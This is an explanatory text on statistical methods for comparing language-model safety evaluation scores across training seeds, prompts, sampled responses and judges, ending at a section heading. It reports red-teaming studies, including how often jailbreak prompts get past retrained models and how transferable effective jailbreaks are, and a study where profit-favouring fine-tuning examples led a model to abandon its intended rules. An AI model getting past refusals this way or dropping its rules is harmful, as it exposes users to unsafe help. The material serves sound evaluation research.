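# Comparing safety evaluation scores across training seeds and prompt sets

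## What varies when a safety evaluation is repeated

A safety evaluation of a language model measures how often the model gives harmful responses when someone asks for them. Researchers use these evaluations to compare two models or two training methods, often by comparing two percentages. For example, one model might respond unsafely 30% of the time and the other 24%. Both percentages would change if the researchers trained the models again, wrote other prompts or sampled other responses. Statistical methods estimate how large those changes would be, and therefore whether the six-point gap is due to the training methods or to chance.

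A *training method* is the whole procedure that produces a model, including the data, architecture, hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) and safety training. A *checkpoint* is the trained model from one run of that procedure.

### From prompt to score

In a typical evaluation, a checkpoint answers every prompt in a *prompt set*, a fixed list of requests. A *judge*, usually another language model but sometimes a person, labels each response safe or unsafe. The *unsafe-response rate* is the fraction of responses labeled unsafe, and a lower rate means a safer model.

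Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, evaluated the safety of models that they had fine-tuned, or trained further on a small extra dataset. Their prompt set was SORRY-Bench, a public benchmark of 440 unsafe requests, ten for each of 44 risk categories. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, which the benchmark's makers had fine-tuned on 2,640 hand-labelled prompt-response pairs, judged whether each response gave substantial help with the request. The score was the share of requests that the tested model fulfilled.

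Chance affects this procedure at several points, beginning with training. A training run starts from random initial weights and processes its data in a random order, and the *training seed* is the number that fixes both. Large models train in stages, and each stage can have its own seed. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) studied prompts that wrap a harmful request in wording meant to get past a model's refusals. Their pretraining seed set the initial weights and the data order for the long first stage, in which a model learns from general text. Their post-training seed set only the order of examples in the instruction and safety training that followed.

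Fixing the training seed does not fully determine the model, because graphics processors do not always carry out the same arithmetic in the same way. Chang and colleagues repeated a pretraining run on their own machines, using the original seed. The jailbreaks that worked on the new model differed from those that worked on the original nearly as much as if they had changed the seed. It is therefore safest to treat a training seed as a label for one particular run.

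The prompts are a second source of variation. Another team asked to write ten requests for each of the same 44 categories would have written different ones, some of them easier to refuse. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in an evaluation as random draws from a very large, unseen population of possible questions. Evaluators don't actually choose questions this way, but the assumption lets them ask how much the score would change with a new set of similar prompts, which is usually what a reader wants to know.

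A model's responses to the same prompt can also vary. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and software draws one token at a time from those probabilities. The *temperature* setting controls how random each draw is; at zero, the software always takes the most probable token. The *sampling seed* is the number that fixes the draws. At an ordinary temperature, the same checkpoint can refuse a prompt in one run and comply with it in the next. Temperature zero removes most of this variation but apparently not all of it. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) still saw labels change between sampling seeds at temperature zero on 5 to 12% of prompts, depending on the model. He attributes this to processor arithmetic and to inconsistency in the judge.

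The judge may label the same response differently on different occasions, which adds noise that averages out over many responses. It may also be consistently lenient or strict, and adding more responses does not correct for that. Two judges that Larsen gave the same rubric and responses agreed on 89.1% of the labels. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that the choice of judge contributed more to the uncertainty of the average score on one safety benchmark than any other source he measured, though he did not vary the training seed.

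### Two meanings of "seed"

Papers on the reliability of safety scores use "random seed" for both the training seed and the sampling seed, often without specifying which. The random seeds in the subtitle of Larsen's paper are sampling seeds. He trained no models and instead put 876 harmful prompts to four finished ones, with five sampling seeds at each of four temperatures. Fraser and colleagues did both kinds of experiment separately. They ran the benchmark five times on the same fine-tuned checkpoint at a temperature of 0.7 to see how repeatable the measurement was. They also repeated the fine-tuning with five training seeds, and in the widest case the scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.82.

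Rerunning an evaluation on one checkpoint cannot show how much the score would change if the model were retrained. Even a thousand reruns would only give a very precise estimate of that checkpoint's average behaviour on those prompts. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) make this point in *The MultiBERTs* about BERT, an early language model. Thousands of papers had reported on BERT's performance, but most published results relied on a small number of released checkpoints. They trained 25 new copies with different initial weights and data order, because the variance due to the pretraining seed cannot be estimated from a single copy.

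Biologists distinguish biological replicates, which are distinct samples such as different animals raised in the same conditions, from technical replicates, which are repeated measurements of one sample (Bell, 2016, *Replicates and repeats*). Retraining a model is equivalent to making a biological replicate, while rerunning the evaluation on the same checkpoint is equivalent to making a technical one.

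Published error bars are hard to interpret because each covers only what the experimenters allowed to vary. *Cooking Up Risks* (2026) reports standard deviations for its FoodGuard-4B model from three training seeds on one shared data split, and notes that they do not cover newly sampled test sets. *HARC* (2026), which proposes a safety training method, uses three training seeds for its own method but only one for each competing method. Readers can see how much the new method's scores vary with retraining but not how much the competing methods' scores do, and a comparison needs both. Messing found several benchmarks whose intervals reflect only repeated runs on the same items, and he advises readers to treat such intervals as lower bounds on the uncertainty.

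### Notation for a single score

It helps to write one label as a sum of parts. Let $Y_{asik}$ be the score of response $k$ to prompt $i$ from the checkpoint that method $a$ produced with training seed $s$. The score is 1 if the judge labels the response unsafe and 0 if safe. Then

$$Y_{asik} = \mu_a + S_{as} + P_{ai} + (SP)_{asi} + e_{asik}$$

The method mean $\mu_a$ is method $a$'s average unsafe-response rate over all possible training runs, prompts and responses. The goal of the comparison is to estimate $\mu_A - \mu_B$. The seed effect $S_{as}$ is how much more or less safe one training run is than the method's average, averaged over prompts. The prompt effect $P_{ai}$ is how much more or less often prompt $i$ draws unsafe responses than the average prompt, averaged over training runs.

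The *seed-by-prompt interaction* $(SP)_{asi}$ covers variation that the seed and prompt effects can't describe, since two checkpoints from one method may have the same overall rate but fail on different prompts. The residual $e_{asik}$ includes randomness in sampling the response and any inconsistency in the judge.

Suppose method A has a mean unsafe-response rate of 0.30. One of its checkpoints averages 0.02 above that mean, and one prompt averages 0.40 above it. On this prompt, the checkpoint's rate is 0.12 lower than the mean plus those two differences, so the chance of an unsafe response is 0.30 + 0.02 + 0.40 − 0.12 = 0.60. Each response scores 1 if unsafe and 0 if safe, so the residual is either +0.40 or −0.60.

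The equation has no term for the judge. When one judge labels every response, its general leniency or strictness is part of $\mu_a$, and if it is more lenient towards one method's style of answer, the estimated difference between the methods will be wrong by that extra leniency. Messing uses a longer equation of the same family, with terms for the judge and its interactions, which requires several judges to label the same responses. Miller uses a simpler one that splits a score into a mean for the question and a random part. Neither Messing's equation nor Miller's has a term for the training seed.

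### Variance, standard error, confidence interval and p-value

The *variance* of a quantity measures its spread as the average squared distance from its mean, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. A label that is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise has variance $p(1-p)$. If the effects in the equation above are independent, their variances add up to the total variance of a score, and each of these variances is called a *variance component*.

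A *standard error* is the standard deviation that an estimate would have if the researchers repeated the whole experiment many times. For the mean of $n$ independent scores, it is the standard deviation of the scores divided by $\sqrt{n}$. The standard error therefore depends on whether the scores are independent and on what repeating the whole experiment includes. Sampling new responses from the same checkpoints does not capture the variation between training runs, so a standard error that covers only new responses differs in meaning from one that also covers new training runs.

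A 95% *confidence interval* usually extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. If researchers computed such intervals repeatedly in valid applications, 95% of them on average would contain the true value (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016, *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*). This does not mean that any single interval has a 95% chance of containing it.

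The *z-score* is the estimated difference divided by its standard error. The *p-value* is the probability of a z-score at least as far from zero as the observed one if the two methods have equal rates and every other assumption behind the calculation holds. A z-score of 1.96 corresponds to a p-value of 0.05. Greenland and colleagues stress the other assumptions because a small p-value shows only that the data fit badly with the full set of assumptions, including equal rates. It does not identify which assumption is false, and it is not the probability that the methods are equal.

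### An invented comparison and a tempting mistake

In this invented example, a laboratory trains five checkpoints with each of two methods, A and B, using a different training seed for each checkpoint. It makes 400 prompts by inserting five different requests into each of 80 *templates*, which are fixed wordings. Every checkpoint gives five responses to every prompt, and one judge labels them all. Of the 10,000 responses from each method's checkpoints, 3,000 are unsafe for method A (30%) and 2,400 for method B (24%).

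With 10,000 labels on each side, the obvious calculation treats every label as a separate piece of evidence. The variance of a label is 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21 for A and 0.24 × 0.76 = 0.1824 for B, and the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.21}{10{,}000} + \frac{0.1824}{10{,}000}} = 0.0063$$

or 0.63 percentage points. The difference of 6 points is 9.6 times as large. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4.8 to 7.2 points, and the p-value is about $10^{-21}$. On these figures the case for method B looks closed.

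The error is in the two divisions by 10,000. Each variance in the numerators is a total over all the components, and most of those components have far fewer than 10,000 independent values behind them:

| Source of variation | Term | Variance component | Independent draws per method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training seed | $S_{as}$ | $\sigma^2_S$ | 5 |
| Prompt | $P_{ai}$ | $\sigma^2_P$ | 400 at most |
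| Seed-by-prompt interaction | $(SP)_{asi}$ | $\sigma^2_{SP}$ | 2,000 at most |
| Sampled response and judge noise | $e_{asik}$ | $\sigma^2_e$ | 10,000 |

All 2,000 responses from one checkpoint share a seed effect. If that training run happened to produce an unusually safe model, all 2,000 will tend to be safer. Similarly, each method's 25 responses to a prompt share a prompt effect. We say "at most" because prompts from the same template may also resemble each other.

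If the laboratory collected 500 responses per prompt instead of five from the same ten checkpoints, the naive formula would misleadingly give a standard error one tenth as large, even though nobody had trained another model or written another prompt.

Statisticians call this mistake *pseudoreplication*. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, gives the example of measuring two rats ten times each, from a population whose true mean is 50. Treating the 20 measurements as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of 32.9 to 40.2, which is narrow and excludes the true mean. Using each rat's average instead gives −46.3 to 119.4. This interval is nearly useless, but it correctly reflects how little one can learn about a population from two rats. Miller warns that evaluators who sample several answers to each question from a language model should likewise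 not pool them all into one standard error, because answers to the same question are not independent.

The laboratory has five checkpoints per method and 400 prompts, which puts it in a much better position than an experiment with two rats. Still, the correct standard error is about four times larger than 0.63 points. The p-value of $10^{-21}$ is evidence against the joint assumption that the rates are equal and the labels are independent. We already know from the experiment's design that the labels are not independent, so the p-value does not by itself show that the rates differ.

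## Deciding what the comparison is meant to show

The invented laboratory's standard error of 0.63 points would be acceptable if the laboratory only wanted to know how its ten existing checkpoints compare on its 400 existing prompts. Only the responses would then vary by chance. The standard error would even be slightly too large, because the variance in the formula includes differences between prompts, which stay the same when the laboratory samples new responses. A claim that method B is safer than method A is broader, because it also covers checkpoints that nobody has trained yet.

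### Fixed and sampled

A source of variation is *fixed* if the claim is about exactly the cases tested, and *sampled* if those cases stand in for others of the same kind. "This checkpoint is safer than that one" holds the training runs fixed, while "this training method is safer" treats them as a sample. Similarly, a claim about one benchmark holds its prompts fixed, and a claim about a kind of request treats them as a sample. This gives four combinations:

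| Claim | Training runs | Prompts | Variation that counts | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This checkpoint scores better than that one on this benchmark | Fixed | Fixed | Responses and judge noise | An auditor checking a reported score |
| This checkpoint is safer than that one for this kind of request | Fixed | Sampled | Prompts, seed-by-prompt interaction, responses and judge noise | Someone choosing a checkpoint to release |
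| This method scores better on this benchmark | Sampled | Fixed | Seeds, seed-by-prompt interaction, responses and judge noise | A researcher comparing methods on a standard test |
| This method is safer for this kind of request | Sampled | Sampled | All four components | A researcher proposing a method for general use |

The interaction between training runs and prompts adds uncertainty to the comparison unless both are fixed. New prompts may expose weaknesses particular to a fixed checkpoint, and a new training run may have different weaknesses on the same prompts.

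Someone releasing a single checkpoint doesn't need to know how another training run would have turned out, but does need to know how the model handles prompts that were not in the test, because users will send them. The same is true of an auditor judging whether a model will resist harmful requests in use. An auditor who is only verifying a developer's benchmark score can hold both the checkpoint and the prompts fixed. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) note in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* that when testers can't retrain a model, for example because they buy access to it, the test data are the only remaining source of variation. With a language model, the sampled responses are another source.

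Researchers who propose a training method hope that other people will use it, so they need to treat their runs as a sample of the runs the method could produce. One checkpoint per method is a weak sample. Chang and colleagues had six models for each of 25 pretraining datasets and compared the datasets by how often their models failed to refuse jailbreak prompts. When they compared a single model from each of two datasets, the result reversed the order of the six-model averages in 23.4% of comparisons.

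The same data can support a narrow claim without supporting a wide one. Sellam and colleagues compared two ways of reducing gender bias in BERT with text whose gendered pronouns had been randomly swapped. They either trained the model on this text from scratch or trained an ordinary BERT on it for another 50,000 steps. They measured bias in 25 checkpoints of each kind, using sentences about 60 occupations. Training from scratch gave less bias on average, with a p-value of 0.132 when they treated both checkpoints and occupations as samples. Holding the occupations fixed lowered the p-value to 0.005, and holding the checkpoints fixed lowered it to 0.053. They warn that the lower values lead to overconfidence, which is true if a reader applies them to the training procedures in general. But 0.005 is a reasonable p-value for the narrower claim that training from scratch gives less measured bias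 on those 60 occupations.

A researcher who had seen all three p-values could choose the claim to suit the result. To prevent this, Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, decide before the analysis which settings to average over. They base the decision on whether the setting is part of the reported result's name. "Two-shot accuracy" includes the number of solved examples in the prompt, so they hold that number fixed and report accuracy separately for each value. Nobody reports accuracy for one particular ordering of the answer options, and the orderings are interchangeable, so they average over them.

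Averaging over settings that should be kept separate can hide a reversal in which model scores higher. On the multiple-choice benchmark ARC-Easy, Li and Ni found that Llama-3.2-3B led Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 points with no solved examples in the prompt and trailed it by 16.6 points with two. The average of the two settings put Qwen2-1.5B 6.4 points ahead. A safety evaluation that mixes plain harmful requests with jailbreaks could hide a reversal in the same way, because one method may do better on the plain requests and worse on the jailbreaks. Li and Ni advise keeping settings separate when in doubt, since this loses only some statistical power if the settings turn out to agree.

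Treating prompts as a sample does not make them representative. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) distinguishes estimating a model's expected error on a particular learning problem from inferring progress on a broader task, such as image classification in general. The broader inference needs evidence about what the benchmark measures, in addition to statistics. In a safety evaluation, an error bar for sampled prompts covers only other prompts that the same process could have produced, which excludes requests in a language the prompt writers never used or a kind of attack they hadn't thought of.

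### Three ways to line up the training runs

If the researchers treat training runs as a sample in their claim, they must also decide how one method's runs correspond to the other's. Sellam and colleagues describe three designs, each with its own version of the resampling procedure.

In a *fixed-baseline* design, researchers train several checkpoints with the new method and compare them with a single existing model. They often have to, because the baseline's developers released only one checkpoint or published only an average score. Sellam and colleagues recommend computing a confidence interval for the new method and reporting where the baseline falls within its distribution. They compared the original BERT with their 25 retrained copies this way. On most tasks the original's score was within the range of the copies, but it beat all 25 at recognizing duplicate questions and did worse than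 all 25 at reading comprehension.

A fixed-baseline comparison can show that a new method tends to produce models that are safer than one particular checkpoint, but not that the new method is better than the one that produced the checkpoint, because a second run of the older method might have scored quite differently. The *HARC* experiments have this limitation because they include only one run of each competing method.

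In a *paired* design, researchers start both methods from the same base checkpoints and analyse the difference between the two models that each checkpoint produces. Sellam and colleagues used this design to test the 50,000 extra steps of training on swapped pronouns. The bias score, a correlation between the model's gender associations and real employment statistics, ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 across the original checkpoints and from 0.0 to 0.4 after the extra training. Most checkpoints became less biased, and the average fall of 0.162 had a p-value of 0.001, even though the overlap between the two ranges makes the benefit look doubtful.

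Pairing helps because whatever the two models in a pair inherit from their base checkpoint tends to cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. Let $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ be the standard deviations of the two methods' scores across training runs, $\rho$ the correlation between paired scores, and $n$ the number of pairs. The variance of the average difference is

$$\frac{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}{n}$$

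If the standard deviations are equal, a correlation of 0.9 reduces the variance to a tenth of what it would be without pairing. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) points out that a correlation of zero gives no benefit and a negative one makes the estimate less precise than independent runs would.

In an *unpaired* design, each method has its own independent training runs. Researchers need this design when the methods cannot share a base checkpoint, for example because their architectures differ. They have no pairs from which to estimate a correlation, so they assume it is zero. This overstates the uncertainty if the true correlation is positive and understates it if the correlation is negative, but Sellam and colleagues consider a negative correlation unlikely.

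The invented laboratory used a different seed for each of its ten checkpoints, so its training runs are unpaired. Its prompts are paired, because every checkpoint answered the same 400. If a prompt raises both methods' unsafe-response rates by the same amount, its effect cancels out in the difference between them.

Safety researchers often start every run from one downloaded base model. However many fine-tuning seeds they use, they have sampled only one pretraining run, so their conclusion applies to that base model. To generalize over pretraining as well, they would need to apply both methods to several base models.

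### When a shared seed number creates no pairing

Training both methods with seeds 1 to 5 creates a paired design in some experiments. Sharma simulated an economy of 100 households in which a government learned its tax policy, with and without a basic income. Each seed fixed the economy's starting conditions and random events as well as the randomness in learning. Across 22 shared seeds, correlations between the results with and without a basic income ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. For one training objective, the 95% interval for the change in wealth inequality, measured by the Gini coefficient, ran from −0.052 to −0.027. When he analysed the same runs as if they were independent, the interval widened to between −0.097 and 0.018.

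Giving two methods the same seed pairs their runs only if the program uses it to make the same random choices for both. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes how this can fail when one seed controls an entire experiment and the methods use neural networks of different sizes. The larger network needs more random numbers for its initial weights, so the two random number generators are in different states when the simulated environment starts. The methods then face different environments despite having the same seed. Using separate generators for the network and the environment solves this problem.

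Reusing a pretraining seed may do little to make language models respond alike. Chang and colleagues correlated the prompt-by-prompt non-refusal rates of pairs of models trained on the same data. The average correlation was 0.985 for models that shared a base checkpoint, 0.844 for models from separate pretraining runs with the same seed, and 0.814 for models from different pretraining seeds. Sharing only the initial weights or only the data order did not detectably raise the correlation.

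These figures measure whether two models fail on the same prompts, whereas the $\rho$ in the variance formula is the correlation between overall scores across training runs. The same experiment allows a rough estimate of $\rho$. Chang and colleagues attributed 32% of the variance in overall non-refusal rates to the base model and 19% to the post-training seed, with the remainder due to the pretraining data. Among models trained on the same data, two that share a base checkpoint should therefore have a correlation of about 32/(32 + 19), or 0.63. The percentages are uncertain, and all these models received the same safety training, so two different methods applied to one base checkpoint might well have a lower correlation. Still, a correlation near 0.63 would remove more than half the variance of the difference, so sharing a base checkpoint is worthwhile.

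Researchers should pair runs that share a base checkpoint and treat language models that share only a seed number as independent. Pairing uncorrelated runs makes the confidence interval wider when there are few runs. With five runs per method, a standard 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors on either side for paired differences, compared with 2.31 for two independent groups. If the correlation is zero, the paired interval is therefore about 20% wider. Bouthillier and colleagues advise pairing whenever there is doubt because useless pairing does no harm, which is nearly true when there are many runs.

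### What should vary besides the seed

So far, "another run of the method" has meant the same procedure with a new training seed. Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, argues that this definition is too narrow for comparing architectures. He classified 85 papers from a large archive of language-processing research by how they used seeds, and judged the use risky in 48. Half of those used a single fixed seed, and the other half compared systems by varying only the seed.

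His objection depends on the purpose of the comparison. If researchers want to compare the best model each architecture can produce, they should tune the seed like any other hyperparameter and test the winner, because most seeds give models that are not the best. If they want to compare everything each architecture can produce, they should also vary the learning rate and other settings, since varying only the seed gives "a small biased slice of the family".

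The advice to pick the best seed suits someone choosing a checkpoint to release, as long as they measure its safety on prompts not used to choose it, since the choice partly selects for luck on the prompts that were used. The advice is less useful for judging a method, because other people who train with the method will not get that particular checkpoint.

The argument about families is stronger, but it depends on what counts as the method. Bethard is comparing architectures, which people can train with many settings. If the method includes its hyperparameters, as it does here, varying the seed samples its runs without bias. He accepts something similar in a footnote, which allows varying only the seed when nothing else about training can change. His objection does apply to a paper that tests one learning rate and claims that a whole type of safety training works better. Sampling "all hyperparameter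 settings" is also difficult in practice, because the average depends on how often each setting appears in the sample. Including many learning rates that no competent researcher would choose could make a good method look unsafe.

Bouthillier and colleagues avoid this difficulty by treating the search for hyperparameters as part of the method. Ideally, researchers would repeat the whole search for every run, so that settings appear as often as the search actually selects them. The usual shortcut is to search once and reuse the result. The runs then share whatever luck was involved in that search, which makes their scores correlated. If $V$ is the variance of one score and $\rho$ is now the average correlation between runs of the same method, the average of $k$ runs has variance

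$$\frac{V}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho V$$

More runs shrink the first term, but the second approaches $\rho V$. With a correlation of 0.5, the average of 100 runs is about as accurate as the average of two independent ones. Varying more things between runs lowers the correlation, which makes the average more accurate even though the individual scores may look more scattered.

They tested this on five tasks involving images, text and protein fragments. The average of up to 100 runs that shared one hyperparameter search and differed only in initial weights was never more accurate than the average of about two ideal runs. When the data split, the data order and the other random choices in training also varied, the average was as accurate as that of between two and 100 ideal runs, depending on the task. Repeating the search for each of 100 runs took 1,070 hours, compared with 21 hours for searching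 once.

These results support varying more than the initial weights, but they don't transfer directly to safety comparisons. The largest source of variance was the data split, which changed the training and test examples together. On the three classification tasks, a simple calculation from the number of test examples accounted for most of that variance. Much of the benefit of varying the data would therefore correspond to using more prompts in a safety evaluation. The results are also limited evidence that initial weights contribute little in language models. The two text tasks always started from the same pretrained BERT and randomized only the weights of a small final classifier, so they don't measure variation between pretraining runs.

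Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen (2022), in their paper on *deep-significance*, a software package for comparing neural networks, agree that runs should ideally differ in hyperparameters as well as seeds. Because that takes so much computation, they follow Bouthillier and colleagues in fixing the hyperparameters after one search and varying as many other random elements as possible. Computation is a serious constraint for language models. Training each of the 25 BERT copies took about four and a half days on 16 specialized processors, and Chang and colleagues cite 7-billion-parameter models whose pretraining runs each used about 15,000 GPU-hours.

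This compromise is reasonable if the claim is only that method B is safer than method A with the settings one search found for each. The two searches also need to be comparable. If a laboratory tunes method B carefully and runs method A with default settings, part of the measured difference may come from the tuning, and training more seeds will not remove that part.

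## How much safety scores move between training runs, prompts and responses

A laboratory that trains only one checkpoint per method has to rely on others' measurements of how much scores change with retraining. Few such measurements exist for safety scores. The most complete are from Chang and colleagues, who varied the pretraining data, both training seeds, the prompts and the responses in one experiment.

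### Average failure rates across 150 models

DataDecide is a public collection of language models that includes three pretraining runs on each of 25 datasets. Chang and colleagues gave each of its 75 base models with 1 billion parameters the same instruction and safety training twice, using a different post-training seed each time. Each of the 150 trained models gave 20 responses to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, for a total of about 9.6 million. The judge model WildGuard labelled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal, and the score was the non-refusal rate.

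The models' average rates differed for three reasons:

| Source of variation in the average rate | Share of variance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining dataset | 49% | 12% to 70% |
| Base model (pretraining run on the same dataset) | 32% | 16% to 59% |
| Post-training seed | 19% | 11% to 37% |

Because the intervals come from resampling only 25 datasets, they are too wide to support the conclusion that data matter more than the pretraining run, for example. But about half of the variance came from differences between models with the same pretraining data and safety training.

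A single model's rate typically differed from its dataset's average by 3.44 percentage points. The dataset averages had a standard deviation of 3.5 points, so the noise in one model's score was about as large as the differences a researcher would be trying to detect. If both spreads followed normal distributions, comparing one model from each of two datasets would rank the datasets in the wrong order about 25% of the time. The observed figure was 23.4%.

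Sampling responses contributed at most 0.2 points to the 3.44-point error, because each model gave about 64,000 responses. Every model answered the same prompts, so the rest of the error comes from training. Averaging the scores of three base models, with one post-training seed each, reduced the error to 1.99 points, which is 3.44 divided by $\sqrt{3}$.

If we divide the 3.44 points in the same proportions as the variance, the standard deviation is about 2.7 points between base models and 2.1 points between post-training seeds. These figures are approximate because the percentages include a correction for judge error and the 3.44 points do not. Using three post-training seeds on a single base model would therefore still leave an error of about 3.0 points, only slightly better than one seed, because all three models share whatever is unusual about that base model.

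### Which prompts fail and how often

Chang and colleagues measured how much two models fail on the same prompts by correlating their non-refusal rates across prompts. Each rate came from only 20 responses, so the rates were noisy and even two identical models would not correlate perfectly. To correct for this, they estimated each model's reliability, $\rho$, by comparing its odd-numbered responses with its even-numbered ones, and divided the raw correlation between models $a$ and $b$ by $\sqrt{\rho_a\rho_b}$.

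They compared pairs of models in three other ways. They took the 10% of prompts that worked best against one model and checked how well those prompts worked against the other. They counted how many prompts that got past one model at least 90% of the time also got past the other that often. Finally, they recorded how often a jailbreak template that scored 10 to 20 points above another on one model scored below it on the other.

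| What the two models share | Correlation across prompts | Success of one model's best prompts on the other, relative to the first | Prompts that work nine times in ten on both | Template leads reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run | 0.984 | 0.994 | 75.0% | 2.2% |
| Pretraining dataset only | 0.811 | 0.931 | 60.9% | 25.3% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 0.919 | 58.7% | 26.6% |

Changing the pretraining seed greatly changed which prompts failed, and changing the dataset as well made little further difference. This held for all 25 datasets. It does not conflict with the variance shares, where the dataset accounted for about half of the variation, because the two analyses measure different things.

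Suppose one model fails on three prompts at rates of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. A second model with rates of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 fails 10 points more often, but the correlation between their rates is 1. A third model with rates of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8 has the same average as the first, but its correlation with the first is only 0.5. A dataset that makes a model more compliant by a similar amount on every prompt raises its failure rate without changing which prompts most often make it fail.

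In the notation for a single score, the seed effect $S_{as}$ raises or lowers a checkpoint's rate on every prompt equally, so it has no effect on the correlation. For two runs of the same method, the corrected correlation is approximately

$$\frac{\sigma^2_P}{\sigma^2_P + \sigma^2_{SP}}$$

A value of 0.811 means the seed-by-prompt interaction makes up about 19% of the variation in failure rates between prompts. When only the post-training seed changes, that share is less than 2%.

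Most of this interaction disappears when we average over prompts. Rates between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 0.25, so an interaction that accounts for 19% of the variance has a variance of at most about 0.05. Averaged over 3,212 independent prompts, that would move a model's score by about 0.4 points. Prompts that share a template are not independent, so the effect could be larger. Because the interaction mostly averages out, two training runs can have similar averages and noticeably different weaknesses.

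The difference matters most to people who search for jailbreaks. One part of the prompt set has 91 templates. The most successful template on one model was also the most successful on a second model in 67% of pairs that shared a pretraining run, and in 27% of pairs that shared only a dataset. Each template had just 5 to 24 prompts, so some of the changes in the top template are due to small samples, but this applies equally to both kinds of pair.

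The paper's title somewhat overstates its results by saying that identically trained models break on different jailbreaks. The prompts that worked best on one model still worked about 93% as often on a model from another pretraining run. Someone who finds effective jailbreaks can expect most of them to work after retraining, but shouldn't expect their ranking to stay the same.

Part of this agreement comes from templates that work on almost every model and requests that almost every model refuses. When Chang and colleagues subtracted the average effects of the template and the request, the gap in correlation between pairs that shared a pretraining run and pairs that shared only a dataset grew from 0.210 to 0.525. They repeated the safety training with different public data on three of the base models. The gap was 0.178, compared with 0.175 for the original data, so it does not seem to depend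 on one safety dataset.

### Repeating only the later stages of training

Most researchers have the resources to repeat fine-tuning but not pretraining. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two harmless instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, and on answers the Llama model had generated. They saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data, so their 150 checkpoints come from 30 training runs, and checkpoints from the same run are not independent replicates.

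The range of 0.73 to 0.82 mentioned earlier came from Llama fine-tuned on Dolly for four passes. Some of that spread comes from sampling responses at a temperature of 0.7. With 440 prompts and a rate near 0.78, this sampling alone would give each score a standard deviation of at most 2 points, and five scores with that much noise would typically span about 4.6 points. The actual span of 9 points suggests the training seed also contributed, but it is the largest among 20 combinations of model, dataset and number of passes, so a typical span would be smaller.

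Their main result holds despite variation of this size, because fine-tuning on Dolly or Alpaca made both models substantially more harmful in every case. The variation does affect comparisons where the difference is smaller. The fine-tuned Llama models were more harmful on average at a temperature of 0.7 than at zero, but the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a researcher who used only one seed could have concluded the opposite.

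In *DACE*, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026) compared two methods that train an attacking model and a defending model against each other. They ran their own method, DACE, and an earlier one, MAGIC, on Qwen2.5-7B with three training seeds each. On 2,000 jailbreak prompts, the attack success rates were 18.1%, 19.8% and 21.2% for MAGIC and 6.2%, 6.8% and 7.6% for DACE. The averages differ by 12.8 points, while the standard deviation across seeds is 1.6 points for MAGIC and 0.7 for DACE. On harmless prompts, the methods' average compliance rates were 94.2% and 94.1%, which Yu and colleagues reasonably treat as no difference.

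Three runs are enough to show that a gap of 12.8 points is unlikely to be due to the training seed, but they give only a rough estimate of how much the scores vary. If scores are normally distributed, a 95% interval for a standard deviation based on three runs extends from about half to six times the estimate. One of the three MAGIC runs is the one its developers published, so the spread could include differences between the two research groups' set-ups.

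In a larger model, the training seed changed the size of the result considerably. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) tested whether training a model to answer in a particular style also made it give stereotyped answers more often. With three training seeds, the share of stereotyped answers rose by 1.24, 0.57 and 0.66 percentage points, so the largest increase was more than twice the smallest. Evaluating one of the checkpoints again changed its score by only 0.013 points, so repeating only the evaluation would have made the result look far more stable than it was.

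Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, studied a more expensive procedure in which they continued a model's pretraining on documents describing the motives they wanted it to have, then fine-tuned it on the task of choosing crews for trading ships. They varied the base model, the amount of extra pretraining and the mix of fine-tuning examples. Agreement across these settings would show that a result is not specific to one of them, but not how much the result would change if they repeated the same training with a new seed.

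Seed variation matters more when the measured effect is small. In one experiment, Baines and colleagues changed 164 of the 8,192 fine-tuning examples to favour profit, and the rate at which the model followed its intended rules fell from 90% to 13%. That 77-point drop is far larger than any seed variation measured in the other experiments. In another experiment, the extra pretraining raised a 27-billion-parameter model's compliance from 26% to 37% on rules that were missing from the fine-tuning examples. That 11-point gain is much less secure, because Fraser and colleagues' scores spanned 9 points when the fine-tuning seed and the sampled responses both varied.

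None of these larger experiments repeated the original pretraining. Chang and colleagues ran the largest study that varies pretraining runs, post-training seeds, prompts and responses together, using models with up to 1 billion parameters. They found the same pattern in models with 150 million and 300 million parameters, where the gap in correlation between pairs that shared a pretraining run and pairs that shared only a dataset was 0.204 and 0.211, respectively. The gap was 0.171 for the 1-billion-parameter models trained on the same dataset. Three sizes within a sevenfold range are too few to predict what happens in models hundreds of times larger.

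The 3.44 points are therefore best treated as a rough guide to how much scores can vary. The figure also depends on how often the models fail, because a rate close to zero has little room to vary. On one benchmark, DACE's attack success rate averaged 0.5%, with a standard deviation across seeds of only 0.2 points.

### Sampling more responses from one checkpoint

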